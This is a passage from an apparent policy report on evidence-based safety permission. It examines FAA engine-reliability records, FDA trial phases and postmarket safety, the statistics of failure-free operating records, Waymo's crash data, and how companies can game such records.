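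The clean start had been weak evidence, since a fleet exactly at the 0.05 limit would average less than one shutdown in 15,000 hours. The FAA similarly concluded that although serious failures in tests may show that an aircraft is not ready, a lack of failures does not prove readiness. It approved the 737 about a year after entry into service, when the fleet had more than 300,000 engine-hours and its shutdown rate had fallen to 0.020.

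The FAA nevertheless thought it could have managed the problems if it had approved the aircraft in April. Boeing's reporting system identified the causes promptly, so the FAA could have ordered corrections or withdrawn approval. That is plausible, but passengers would have been crossing remote areas on those engines while Boeing and the FAA dealt with the faults.

The 15,000-hour figure is still used in Appendix K's third route, the combined method. The manufacturer must meet the Early ETOPS requirements for design, testing and problem tracking, but 15,000 engine-hours of service replace most of the special flight-test programme. It must still run a flight test of how the crew would handle a diversion with an engine out and other systems failing. The 737's experience makes it hard to argue that 15,000 hours prove much about the shutdown rate, but they add some evidence from real use to a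 case based mainly on engineering.

Manufacturers can thus choose to submit an operating record, engineering evidence or a mixture, and the FAA aims for the same shutdown rates in each case. A service record is stronger evidence because it shows that a fleet has achieved the rate, while design work and tests give reason to expect that it will. The FAA conceded in 2003 that its design and test requirements did not guarantee reliability in service, and it relied on reporting and correction after approval to make up the difference.

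### Why the method suits engines

Engine shutdowns are rare for any one passenger, but a fleet has enough of them to measure the rate. At 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, twin-engine aircraft on eight-hour flights have about one shutdown every 6,200 flights, or roughly one a week at 1,000 flights a day, according to Defense Daily. An aircraft maker can therefore see within months or a few years whether its engines are near the limit, and can often find out why they fail.

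A shutdown is also usually survivable, because the other engine can carry the aircraft to an airport. The world-fleet rate includes flights on ordinary routes, where an airport is close. Airlines can therefore build a record where a failure does little harm, and the FAA can use it to decide whether the same aircraft may fly where a failure would be more serious. If every engine failure caused a crash, too many people would die during the flying hours needed to measure the rate.

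The third advantage is reporting. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about every unplanned in-flight shutdown, and a stopped engine is hard to overlook. Even so, airlines argued over what should count as a shutdown. When the FAA proposed its 2007 rule, Continental and United worried that events in which the crew had not shut the engine down would count against them. Many other commenters wanted fewer events to count, or milder consequences for a high shutdown rate.

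The system appears to have improved engines as well as measured them. Before ETOPS began in 1985, the FAA regarded 0.02 as the best shutdown rate the industry could achieve, but by 2007 rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower. The FAA credits better designs and the maintenance that manufacturers and airlines undertook to stay within the limits. Engines would probably have improved somewhat anyway, but a lower rate opened longer routes, which gave manufacturers a strong commercial reason to correct even minor causes of shutdowns.

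The shutdown rate covers only one kind of danger. It would not have revealed the flight-control fault behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. It also misses some ways of losing both engines. In August 2001 a twin-engine airliner over the Atlantic leaked fuel without its crew realising, and had to land without power. The FAA addressed that danger with a design requirement for an alert that warns the crew while there is still enough fuel to divert.

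## How do drug trials build a record before approval?

Before an American company may sell a new drug, it must show from trials in people that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the evidence. *Certified Safe* uses this system as its model for frontier AI. As with test miles and engine-hours, regulators allow more as the record grows. But drug regulators also review how the company will collect the evidence, and they can stop it from doing so badly.

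### From animals to patients

A company first studies a substance in the laboratory and in animals to learn what it does to the body and which doses are poisonous. It then sends the FDA these results and a plan for the first human trial in an investigational new drug application. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trial may begin.

The FDA can stop a trial at any phase by ordering a clinical hold, for example because the risk to participants is unreasonable. In the later phases, it can also stop a trial whose design is clearly too poor to meet its objectives, as FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* explains. Such a trial would expose patients to risk without producing useful evidence.

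The federal rule *Phases of an investigation* (eCFR) divides human testing before approval into three phases, and a fourth may follow. The typical lengths below come from UNC's *Summary of the Clinical Trial Phases*.

| Phase | People | Typical length | What the company wants to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80, often healthy volunteers | Several months | How the body handles the drug, and which side effects appear as the dose rises |
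| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Whether the drug seems to work, and its common short-term side effects |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and what the label should tell doctors |
| 4 (after approval) | Several thousand patients | Varies | Rarer and longer-term effects |

Running the small trials first limits how many people a bad drug can hurt. Suppose a drug seriously harms one person in ten. If 80 people take it in Phase 1, about eight will be harmed, and the company will almost certainly stop. If the company had started with 3,000 people, about 300 would have been harmed. A reaction that affects one person in 100 could easily be missed in Phase 1, but it would produce about three cases among 300 patients in Phase 2. A reaction that affects one person in 1,000 would probably not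 appear until Phase 3. Each phase therefore screens out the harms that are common enough to make the next, larger phase unacceptable.

The numbers of people in each phase are typical ranges, not thresholds for moving to the next. A company needs to know enough about the drug's behaviour to design a good Phase 2 trial, and it needs preliminary evidence that the drug works before it begins Phase 3. According to the FDA, about a third of drugs in Phase 2 move on, as do 25 to 30% of those in Phase 3, so about one in eleven drugs that enter Phase 2 gets through both.

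Approval removes most of the limits on a drug's use at once. A drug that a few thousand people have taken under close supervision can reach millions within a few years, prescribed by doctors who are not running a trial. Aviation regulators, by contrast, raised the limit on how far twin-engine aircraft could fly from an airport in stages over decades.

### A minimum number of patients

Regulators do set a minimum record for one large class of drugs, those that people will take for more than six months, continuously or on and off, for conditions that do not threaten their lives. The minimum is in *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline from ICH, then called the International Conference on Harmonisation, on which regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed. The FDA put the guideline into effect in March 1995 (FDA, *The Extent of Population Exposure Required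 to Assess Clinical Safety*, 1995), and the European Medicines Agency still lists it as the current version (EMA, *ICH E1 Population exposure*).

Under the guideline, a company should have given the drug to about 1,500 people in all, including those who took it only briefly. Of these, 300 to 600 should have taken it for six months and 100 for at least a year, at the doses that doctors will prescribe. Regulators in the United States and Japan must have the one-year data before they approve the drug, but those in Europe may receive it afterwards.

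The guideline bases these numbers on past experience of when side effects appear, the probability of detecting them, and what is practical. Most side effects first appear, and are most frequent, in the first few months of treatment. The six-month group should be large enough to show whether common side effects become more or less frequent with time, and to reveal delayed ones that affect roughly 0.5 to 5% of patients. If a side effect affects one patient in 200, the bottom of that range, a group of 600 has about a 95% chance of including at least one case, and a group of 300 about 78%.

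The one-year group exists because some serious harms may emerge only after six months. If none of 100 patients has a serious reaction in a year, the company can be reasonably sure that the true one-year rate is no higher than 3%. If the rate were exactly 3%, a group of 100 would have no cases only about 5% of the time. ICH acknowledges that the choice of 100 is "to a large extent a judgement".

Regulators thus chose the ICH numbers according to how common a side effect must be for a trial to find it, whereas the California DMV based its 50,000 miles on what earlier applicants had done. Under the guideline, regulators do not expect trials to characterise events that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. Even if none of the 1,500 people has a serious reaction, the true rate of such reactions could still be about one in 500.

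The minimum record is larger if animal studies or related drugs suggest a delayed harm, if the drug offers only a small benefit, or if healthy people will take it to prevent a disease that most of them would never get. A smaller record may be enough if few people have the condition. Japan has accepted as few as 500 patients, because it also requires surveillance after approval. The FAA is similarly willing to accept less airline service from a manufacturer that promises to track and fix problems later.

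The guideline sets no maximum rate of side effects. As in California, the company knows how large its record must be but not how good the results must be. Because the FDA weighs each drug's harms against its benefits, a rate that would rule out a sleeping pill may be acceptable in a cancer drug.

### What a trial has that test miles lack

Some patients fall ill or die whether or not they take a new drug, so a count of bad events among those who take it does not show how many the drug caused. Most large trials therefore include a control group, whose members receive a placebo or an existing treatment. Researchers assign people to the groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance in age, health and other traits. A placebo group shows how many bad events would have happened without the drug, and a group on an existing treatment allows researchers to compare the new drug with it.

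A recent trial of Zepzelca, a drug for small cell lung cancer, shows why trials need a control group. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the trial enrolled 724 people whose cancer had grown after earlier chemotherapy. Half of those who took Zepzelca alone were still alive at 8.7 months, while half of the control group, on standard chemotherapy, were still alive at 10.7 months. The comparison showed that the drug had not lengthened patients' lives, which would have been hard to tell from the 8.7-month figure alone.

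Test miles and engine-hours have no equivalent of this control group. The FAA compares an engine with a fixed limit, which works because a healthy engine almost never stops. A robotaxi company can compare its crashes with those of human drivers, but the humans drive on different routes, at different hours and in different weather, and were not randomly assigned to those conditions.

The molecule also stays the same throughout a trial, so every result bears on the product that the company will sell. Robotaxi companies and engine makers, by contrast, can change their product after building much of its record. A drug company can rarely fix a drug that fails, so it usually has to start again with another molecule or look for another disease to treat with the drug.

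The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, called an indication, much as the California DMV approves a vehicle for particular roads and hours. Zepzelca has a second indication, as maintenance treatment alongside another drug, and the company ran a separate trial for it. When the FDA withdrew the first indication in September 2026, the second remained approved.

Finally, the company declares in advance which outcome will decide whether the drug has succeeded. If researchers could choose afterwards among 20 unrelated outcomes, a useless drug would probably look good on one of them by luck. In the trial, treatment caused severe side effects in 35% of patients who took Zepzelca alone and 64.4% of those on standard chemotherapy. But the company had named survival as the main goal, and the trial failed on that measure. California's rules for self-driving cars do not require companies to say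 beforehand what result would count as a failure.

One trial can still mislead by chance. Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in a single trial, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in both of two independent trials. A 1962 law required "adequate and well-controlled" trials, and the FDA generally took this to mean at least two. That norm has weakened. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that 59.1% of new drugs approved in 2016 had three or more trials behind them, but 69.4% of those approved in 2024 had only one.

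The FDA has since made one trial its standard request. Two of its senior officials, Prasad and Makary (2026), announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that a single good trial would normally be enough if other evidence supported it, such as an understanding of how the drug works or data on similar drugs. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, Al-Faruque (2026) reports that former FDA officials criticised how the agency had developed and announced the policy. A single large trial may well be better evidence of benefit than two small ones, but unless the remaining trial grows, dropping the second one reduces the number of patients in whom a side effect could appear.

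### What the record misses

Nicholas Downing and colleagues, in a 2017 paper in the medical journal *JAMA*, tracked safety problems that emerged after approval in all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new "boxed" warnings (the most prominent kind on a label) and public safety announcements from the FDA. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 drugs, or 32%, had at least one of these events. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, breaks the 123 events down into three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 announcements.

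The median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years, according to KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals*. One reason is that most of the main trials behind approvals involved fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less, as earlier work by the same research group had found. One of the three withdrawn drugs, the psoriasis treatment Raptiva, raised the risk of a fatal brain infection so rare that a trial of this size would usually miss it.

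*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, a newer and larger study by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, followed 560 drugs approved from 2001 through 2019 until the end of 2024. The FDA took at least one of the same three kinds of action on 130 of them, or 23.2%, a lower share than in the earlier study. Only 1.4% of the 560 left the market for safety reasons, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*.

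Three-quarters of the drugs needed no new warning, and those that did may still be worth taking, so the trials seem to have caught most of the serious problems. But the FDA can act only on harms that somebody notices and reports, and reporting by doctors and patients is mostly voluntary. Doernberg and colleagues found that, among drugs approved since late 2013, those for rare diseases went roughly eight times as long before a first safety action, although the estimate is imprecise. These drugs may be safer, but it is at least as likely that harms take longer to show up when few people take the drug. Some gaps in the record are also someone's fault, as a later dispute over heart attacks in trials of the painkiller Vioxx showed.

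Phase 4 exists to fill some of these gaps. The FDA can require a company to run a further study, for instance when the agency knows of a serious risk, but by then the company is already selling the drug. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, a treatment for rare autoimmune diseases. FDA experts argued against approving it, partly because the safety data were limited, but the agency approved it in 2021 and required a safety study of 300 patients. By the autumn of 2025 the company had enrolled 21. Meanwhile the FDA had identified dozens of cases in which the drug had possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the side effects the study was supposed to evaluate.

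Hilzenrath found hundreds of such studies behind schedule. RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* reports a more favourable account from the FDA. Both can be true, since hundreds of late studies may still be a minority of the total.

### Approval first, evidence later

Some patients cannot wait for a Phase 3 trial. In 1992, under pressure from patient advocates, the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions. A company can win approval based on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict that patients will live longer or feel better. It must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether they do. If the drug fails that trial, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

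The FDA approved Zepzelca this way in June 2020 because it shrank tumours, and withdrew that approval on 30 September 2026, after the 724-person trial had failed. For more than six years, doctors could prescribe it for a use in which it did not lengthen lives.

Companies have delivered the later evidence slowly and unevenly. In a 2024 study, Liu and colleagues examined 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs for which companies had had more than five years to run confirmatory trials. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that 22% had been withdrawn and 15% still had trials under way after a median of 6.3 years. Oncology Nursing News' *Less than half of recently approved cancer drugs show a clinical benefit* reports that the FDA had converted the other 29 to regular approval, but that only 20 of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. At least nine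 therefore won regular approval without showing one. This is possible because the FDA sometimes accepts a surrogate endpoint in the confirmatory trial as well.

Liu and colleagues found that the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years between 2013 and 2017.

Early permission also has benefits. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, who took cancer drugs under accelerated approval. They estimated that these patients gained about 76,000 years of life in total, compared with the treatments they would otherwise have had. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. More than half of the patients took drugs for uses with no proven survival benefit, and 17% took them for uses that the FDA later withdrew.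 The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion. The FDA could not have known in 2012 which three approvals would help patients most, so a stricter rule might have delayed those along with the failures.

Safety problems are common among these drugs too. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, found that 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%) had a safety action after approval, at a median of 2.2 years. This figure is not directly comparable with the 23% for drugs in general, because it includes ordinary label warnings, which Doernberg and colleagues did not count. New boxed warnings were added for 11.5% of the cancer drugs, against 14.5% of drugs in general. The comparison is rough, because the two studies followed drugs for different lengths of time, but it does not suggest that accelerated approval lets through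 many more of the worst hazards.

Accelerated approval weakens a company's incentive to finish testing its drug quickly. Before approval, every month of delay in a trial costs the company sales. Once the drug is on sale, a confirmatory trial can only lead the company to keep its approval or lose it. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a study of 102 accelerated cancer approvals that the FDA eventually converted to full approval, found that confirmatory trials tended to finish soonest for the most beneficial drugs, and concluded that doctors and patients should treat a delay as a warning. Good drugs may produce clear results faster, but a company with doubts about its drug also has less reason to hurry.

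Congress responded in 2022 with a law that lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before granting accelerated approval. When it does, the company must start building the full record while it still needs the agency's permission. The FDA does not have to use this power, however, and when a reporter asked in early 2023, the agency would not say whether it had changed its practice, according to KUNC's *The FDA recently gained more leverage over pharmaceutical companies* (2023).

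## How much does a clean operating record prove?

A clean record can come from a safe product or from a dangerous one that has been lucky so far. Luck becomes less plausible as the record grows, and simple arithmetic shows how quickly. By that measure, the engine-hours the FAA requires are fairly informative, but California's test miles provide almost no evidence of how often a car crashes.

### The failure-free formula

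Suppose a car has a fixed chance F of failing in any one mile. Its chance of completing a mile without failure is R = 1 − F, and its chance of completing n such miles in a row is R^n. If R^n is below 5%, a car with failure rate F would rarely produce so clean a record, so an observer can reject F, and any higher rate, with 95% confidence. For a confidence level C, the number of clean miles needed is

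n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 95% confidence the top of the fraction is ln(0.05), or about −3. When F is small, ln(R) is almost exactly −F. The formula then shrinks to n ≈ 3/F, which statisticians call the rule of three: after n clean trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A million clean miles rule out rates above about three failures per million miles.

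The 95% means that a car worse than the bound would produce a record this clean at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the car is safe.

### Miles needed to match human drivers

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. They took their benchmarks from American roads in 2013, when every 100 million miles of driving brought 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes. All their results assume 95% confidence:

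| What the company wants to show | Miles needed, judged by deaths | By reported injuries | By reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, after no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

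The 275 million miles is a minimum, and it comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, and a car would have to be about 13 times safer than a human driver to have an 80% chance. If one person died along the way, the company would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim.

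Estimating the death rate takes far more miles than bounding it, because the estimate depends on a count of deaths, and small counts vary a lot by chance. The margin of error on a count is usually about twice its square root. Kalra and Paddock calculated that bringing that margin down to 20% of the count would take 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. They also treated the human rate as fixed, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

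A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and 400 years to cover the 8.8 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. But Kalra (2016) noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks to cover the 275 million. A company can put 10,000 driverless cars on the road only if regulators allow it, so the best evidence for granting wide permission comes mostly after regulators have granted it.

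### What the legal minimums show

A minimum record is informative if an unacceptable product would probably fail several times in the course of it. Three expected failures is a reasonable floor, since a product that should fail three times has only a 5% chance of not failing at all. The legal minimums vary widely by this standard:

| Minimum record | Result | Rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
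|---|---|---|
| 50,000 test miles (California, light vehicles) | No crashes | Above about 6,000 crashes per 100 million miles |
| 500,000 test miles (California, trucks) | No crashes | Above about 600 crashes per 100 million miles |
| 250,000 engine-hours (ETOPS, up to 180 minutes) | 5 shutdowns | Above about 0.042 shutdowns per 1,000 hours |
| 1,500 patients (long-term drugs) | No serious reactions | Above about 1 patient in 500 |

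The bound of 6,000 crashes per 100 million miles is about 30 times the human rate of 190. A car that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would average about one crash in 50,000 miles and would have a 39% chance of having none. Waymo, which runs most of America's robotaxis, explains on its safety page that most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the 190 crashes per 100 million miles in 2022 involved 330 crashed vehicles. A test fleet counts its own crashed vehicles, which makes 330 the fairer benchmark. The bound is still 18 times that rate, and a car ten times worse than human drivers would have a 19% chance of a clean record. A clean record is also the best case, because California lets companies apply even after crashes.

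A clean record over San Francisco's proposed minimum of 1 million miles would be much stronger evidence. It would rule out a crash rate above 300 per 100 million miles, which is close to the human rate, but it would still provide almost no evidence about deaths.

The FAA's requirement for engines is the strongest of the four. The limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours allows five in 250,000 hours, and an engine with a true rate of 0.05 would have five or fewer only about 1.5% of the time. The test is less reliable for engines just above the limit, since one with a true rate of 0.03 would pass about 24% of the time. It is also weaker for the longest routes, where the limit is 0.01 and an engine with a true rate of 0.02 has about a 12% chance of meeting it over the same number of hours. By comparison, an engine with a true rate of 0.05 would have had a 47% chance of matching the new Boeing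 737's 15,000 clean hours.

Drug trials with 1,500 patients in total give a useful bound on common harms, but a reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 22% chance of not appearing in them. If 10 million people later took the drug, about 10,000 would have the reaction.

### When the arithmetic fails

The formula treats every mile as an independent trial with the same chance of failure. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use the same model in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, but accept that it may not hold. A hundred cars running the same software will probably treat the same junction in the same way, so their hundred trips through it provide less evidence than a hundred independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who doubts that test results are independent and is sure that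 the software contains some fault. As clean tests accumulate, this assessor's confidence in the software eventually falls, because a very long clean run may mean only that the tests resemble each other.

The model also requires that the product stay unchanged. Fixing faults should improve safety, but a repair can introduce a worse fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that the only way to be confident in a repair seems to be to run the repaired software for a long time without failure. A company that combines miles from many versions is assuming that no update made the product less safe.

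A clean record depends on the operating conditions as much as on the product. A fault that appears only in snow will not show up on dry roads, however many miles a car drives, yet the rule of three will still give a low upper bound on the car's failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini found no way to predict software's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment was.

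Finally, an operating record includes only the failures that somebody notices and records. American drivers do not report about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police, according to federal estimates that Waymo cites. The missing reports make human drivers look safer than they are, just as a company's unreported failures make its product look safer.

### Very high reliability

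Some systems have to be so reliable that no test could confirm they are reliable enough. Aviation authorities, for example, wanted catastrophic failures of critical airliner systems to occur less than once in a billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

They worked out how much a clean test contributes to confidence in a system of this kind. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about how reliable the software is, and then watches it run without failure for t₀ hours. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is

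t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half. After 1,000 clean hours there is an even chance of another 1,000, and an even chance of a billion clean hours requires a billion clean hours of testing. An observer can be more confident than this only by starting with strong beliefs about the system's reliability. To conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that the median life is a million hours, the observer must more or less have believed in a million hours at the start.

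Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli reached much the same conclusion for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Testing 100 copies at once until the first failure would take about 11,400 years on average. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, and a single failure would still be a poor basis for an estimate.

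Butler and Finelli then asked whether engineers could save time by fixing faults as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement. They took a program from an earlier experiment whose failure rate had fallen steadily over six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years, because faults that cause frequent failures show up first and rare ones last. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in tests of a command and control system, where almost 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.7 times longer.

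The human driving standard is less demanding than this. At 25 miles per hour, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as "moderate reliability". A large fleet can therefore drive enough to measure a death rate that low.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by the main conclusion of their earlier work but denied having set a fixed limit on what anyone could prove. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the doubt shifted to whether the simulation matched reality and caught failures. They repeated that regulators could set less stringent requirements at first, provided everyone treated this as a political decision about acceptable risk and did not stretch the technical evidence to justify it.

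### Adding other evidence

RAND's calculation uses only the miles driven, leaving out everything else a company knows about its car. Zhao and colleagues replied with a method that combines the road record with earlier evidence, such as simulations and checks on the simple backup systems that bring a car to a safe stop. This Bayesian method starts with a prior, the assessor's beliefs before seeing the record, and updates it as miles accumulate.

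The difficulty is that the answer can depend heavily on the exact prior, and few assessors could defend a complete set of beliefs about every possible failure rate. In the approach of Zhao and colleagues, called conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor has to state only a few beliefs. One is the probability θ that the car meets its engineering goal, a failure rate ε well below the required rate p. The method then finds the most pessimistic prior consistent with those beliefs. If n miles pass without failure, the assessor's confidence that the car meets the requirement is at least

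θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here the requirement is RAND's human death rate, and the goal is a death rate 100 times lower. An assessor who starts 90% sure that the car meets the goal needs about 69 million clean miles to become 95% sure that it is at least as safe as a human driver. An assessor who starts 50% sure needs about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure, and one who starts 10% sure needs about 476 million. The method also works when there are a few failures, which matters for cars because some crashes are inevitable.

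*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concluded that a fairly high prior confidence of 90% could reduce the necessary testing to a feasible amount. That is right, but the 90% is then difficult to justify. Littlewood and Strigini had considered a developer whose method had always worked before. Starting from ignorance, n successes in n projects give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next will succeed, so even after ten perfect projects the next has a 1 in 12 chance of failure. Strigini (2025) also observed, in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, that the expensive analyses behind claims of very rare accidents are often wrong. An assessor who treats such an analysis as nearly certain therefore gains little from correct Bayesian arithmetic.

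Researchers have more recently tried to use the operating record as it grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a company deploys in stages. Each stage is small enough that the existing evidence supports a claim about it, and safe driving in that stage then supports a claim about a larger one. The FAA extended ETOPS limits gradually in a similar way. The paper also covers work that applies evidence from one software version to the next by explicitly assuming that the new version is an improvement.

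### Waymo's record

Waymo's record is now large enough to test these ideas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 5,400 times California's minimum for driverless testing. RAND's fleet of 100 cars would need more than 12 years to drive that far. Waymo (2026) had reported 220 million miles through March, so it now adds roughly 50 million a quarter.

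Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same places:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The percentages imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large. RAND's figures were so high partly because they were for a car only 20% safer than human drivers. A reduction of 80% or more can be detected much sooner.

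Waymo counts its crashes from reports that federal rules require. Its human benchmarks come from police reports and mileage data for the areas where it operates, excluding freeways. They are weighted toward the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, but does not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments. It counts every crash regardless of fault.

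These are a company's calculations about its own product. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defended them but conceded that outside analysis would be more credible. An outside analysis came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

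The two studies use very different benchmarks for human drivers' injury crashes in San Francisco, 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's and 1.27 in the IIHS's. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, and much of the rest probably comes from its focus on busier streets, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Both studies still find a large reduction, 90% in Waymo's and 76% in the IIHS's. Insurance claims also show a large reduction. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars.

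The IIHS study's estimates remained uncertain for categories with few crashes. Waymo had three reportable crashes with cyclists, and the confidence interval ran from 62% fewer than human drivers to 3.7 times as many. Waymo's own data, which cover five times the mileage, include nine cyclist crashes with injuries, where 65 were expected.

Teoh and colleagues also caution that 31 of the 64 crashed cars were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the rate of airbag crashes fell just as far. The results also don't carry over to other companies. Cruise had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS sample, but nobody outside the company could calculate a rate because, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, federal rules make companies report crashes but not miles. *Where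 ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data but cannot show who crashes more often.

The main gap in Waymo's record is evidence about deaths. Waymo has driven nearly the 275 million miles in RAND's best case, but that case requires no deaths, and Waymo doesn't yet report fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, said Waymo would need a billion miles. At RAND's rate for human drivers, there would be about 11 deaths over that distance, so five or fewer would be good evidence that Waymo's cars kill fewer people. Koopman also noted that most of the driving so far had been in fairly easy conditions. Waymo acknowledges on its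 page that its current cities have little snow, and its published comparison excludes freeways.

Critics also dispute which human drivers the cars should be compared with. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* reports that Koopman would prefer to compare the cars with a "careful and competent" driver. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate. Beating the average is enough to reduce crashes if the cars replace typical driving, but a city replacing professional drivers would want a different benchmark. A report by Impact NYC claimed that Waymo had a higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths than New York's for-hire vehicles. Miller (2026) called that claim wrong. Waymo has had so few serious crashes that reclassifying a handful could change the comparison considerably.

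The 271 million miles also span many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting the record would weaken the statistics, and it relies on its safety case to judge each new release. A bad release would show up in the road record only after some delay. The fleet drives about 4 million miles and has around three injury crashes a week. If an update doubled the crash rate, five or six in one week could easily be bad luck, but 23 in a month instead of 11 would be hard to miss. A doubling of the far rarer crashes that seriously injure or kill someone would take years to detect at the current mileage.

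## How can an operating record be gamed?

The arithmetic of a clean record starts from a count of exposure and a count of failures, and a company that wants wider permission, unlike a developer trying to stay below a compute threshold, gains from extra exposure and missing failures. Companies can distort a record by changing any of six things:

| What changes | Effect on the record | Case |
|---|---|---|
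| The exposure | The miles come from easier conditions than the comparison or permission covers | Tesla's Autopilot figures |
| The definition of failure | Fewer events count | Apple's disengagement reports |
| The disclosure | Officials do not hear of a failure the company knows about | Cruise's collision in 2023 |
| The product | An older design's record stands in for a new one's | Boeing's 737 MAX |
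| The published results | Outsiders see an incomplete count of harms | Merck's painkiller Vioxx |
| The place | The company operates where nobody asks for a record | Uber's move to Arizona |

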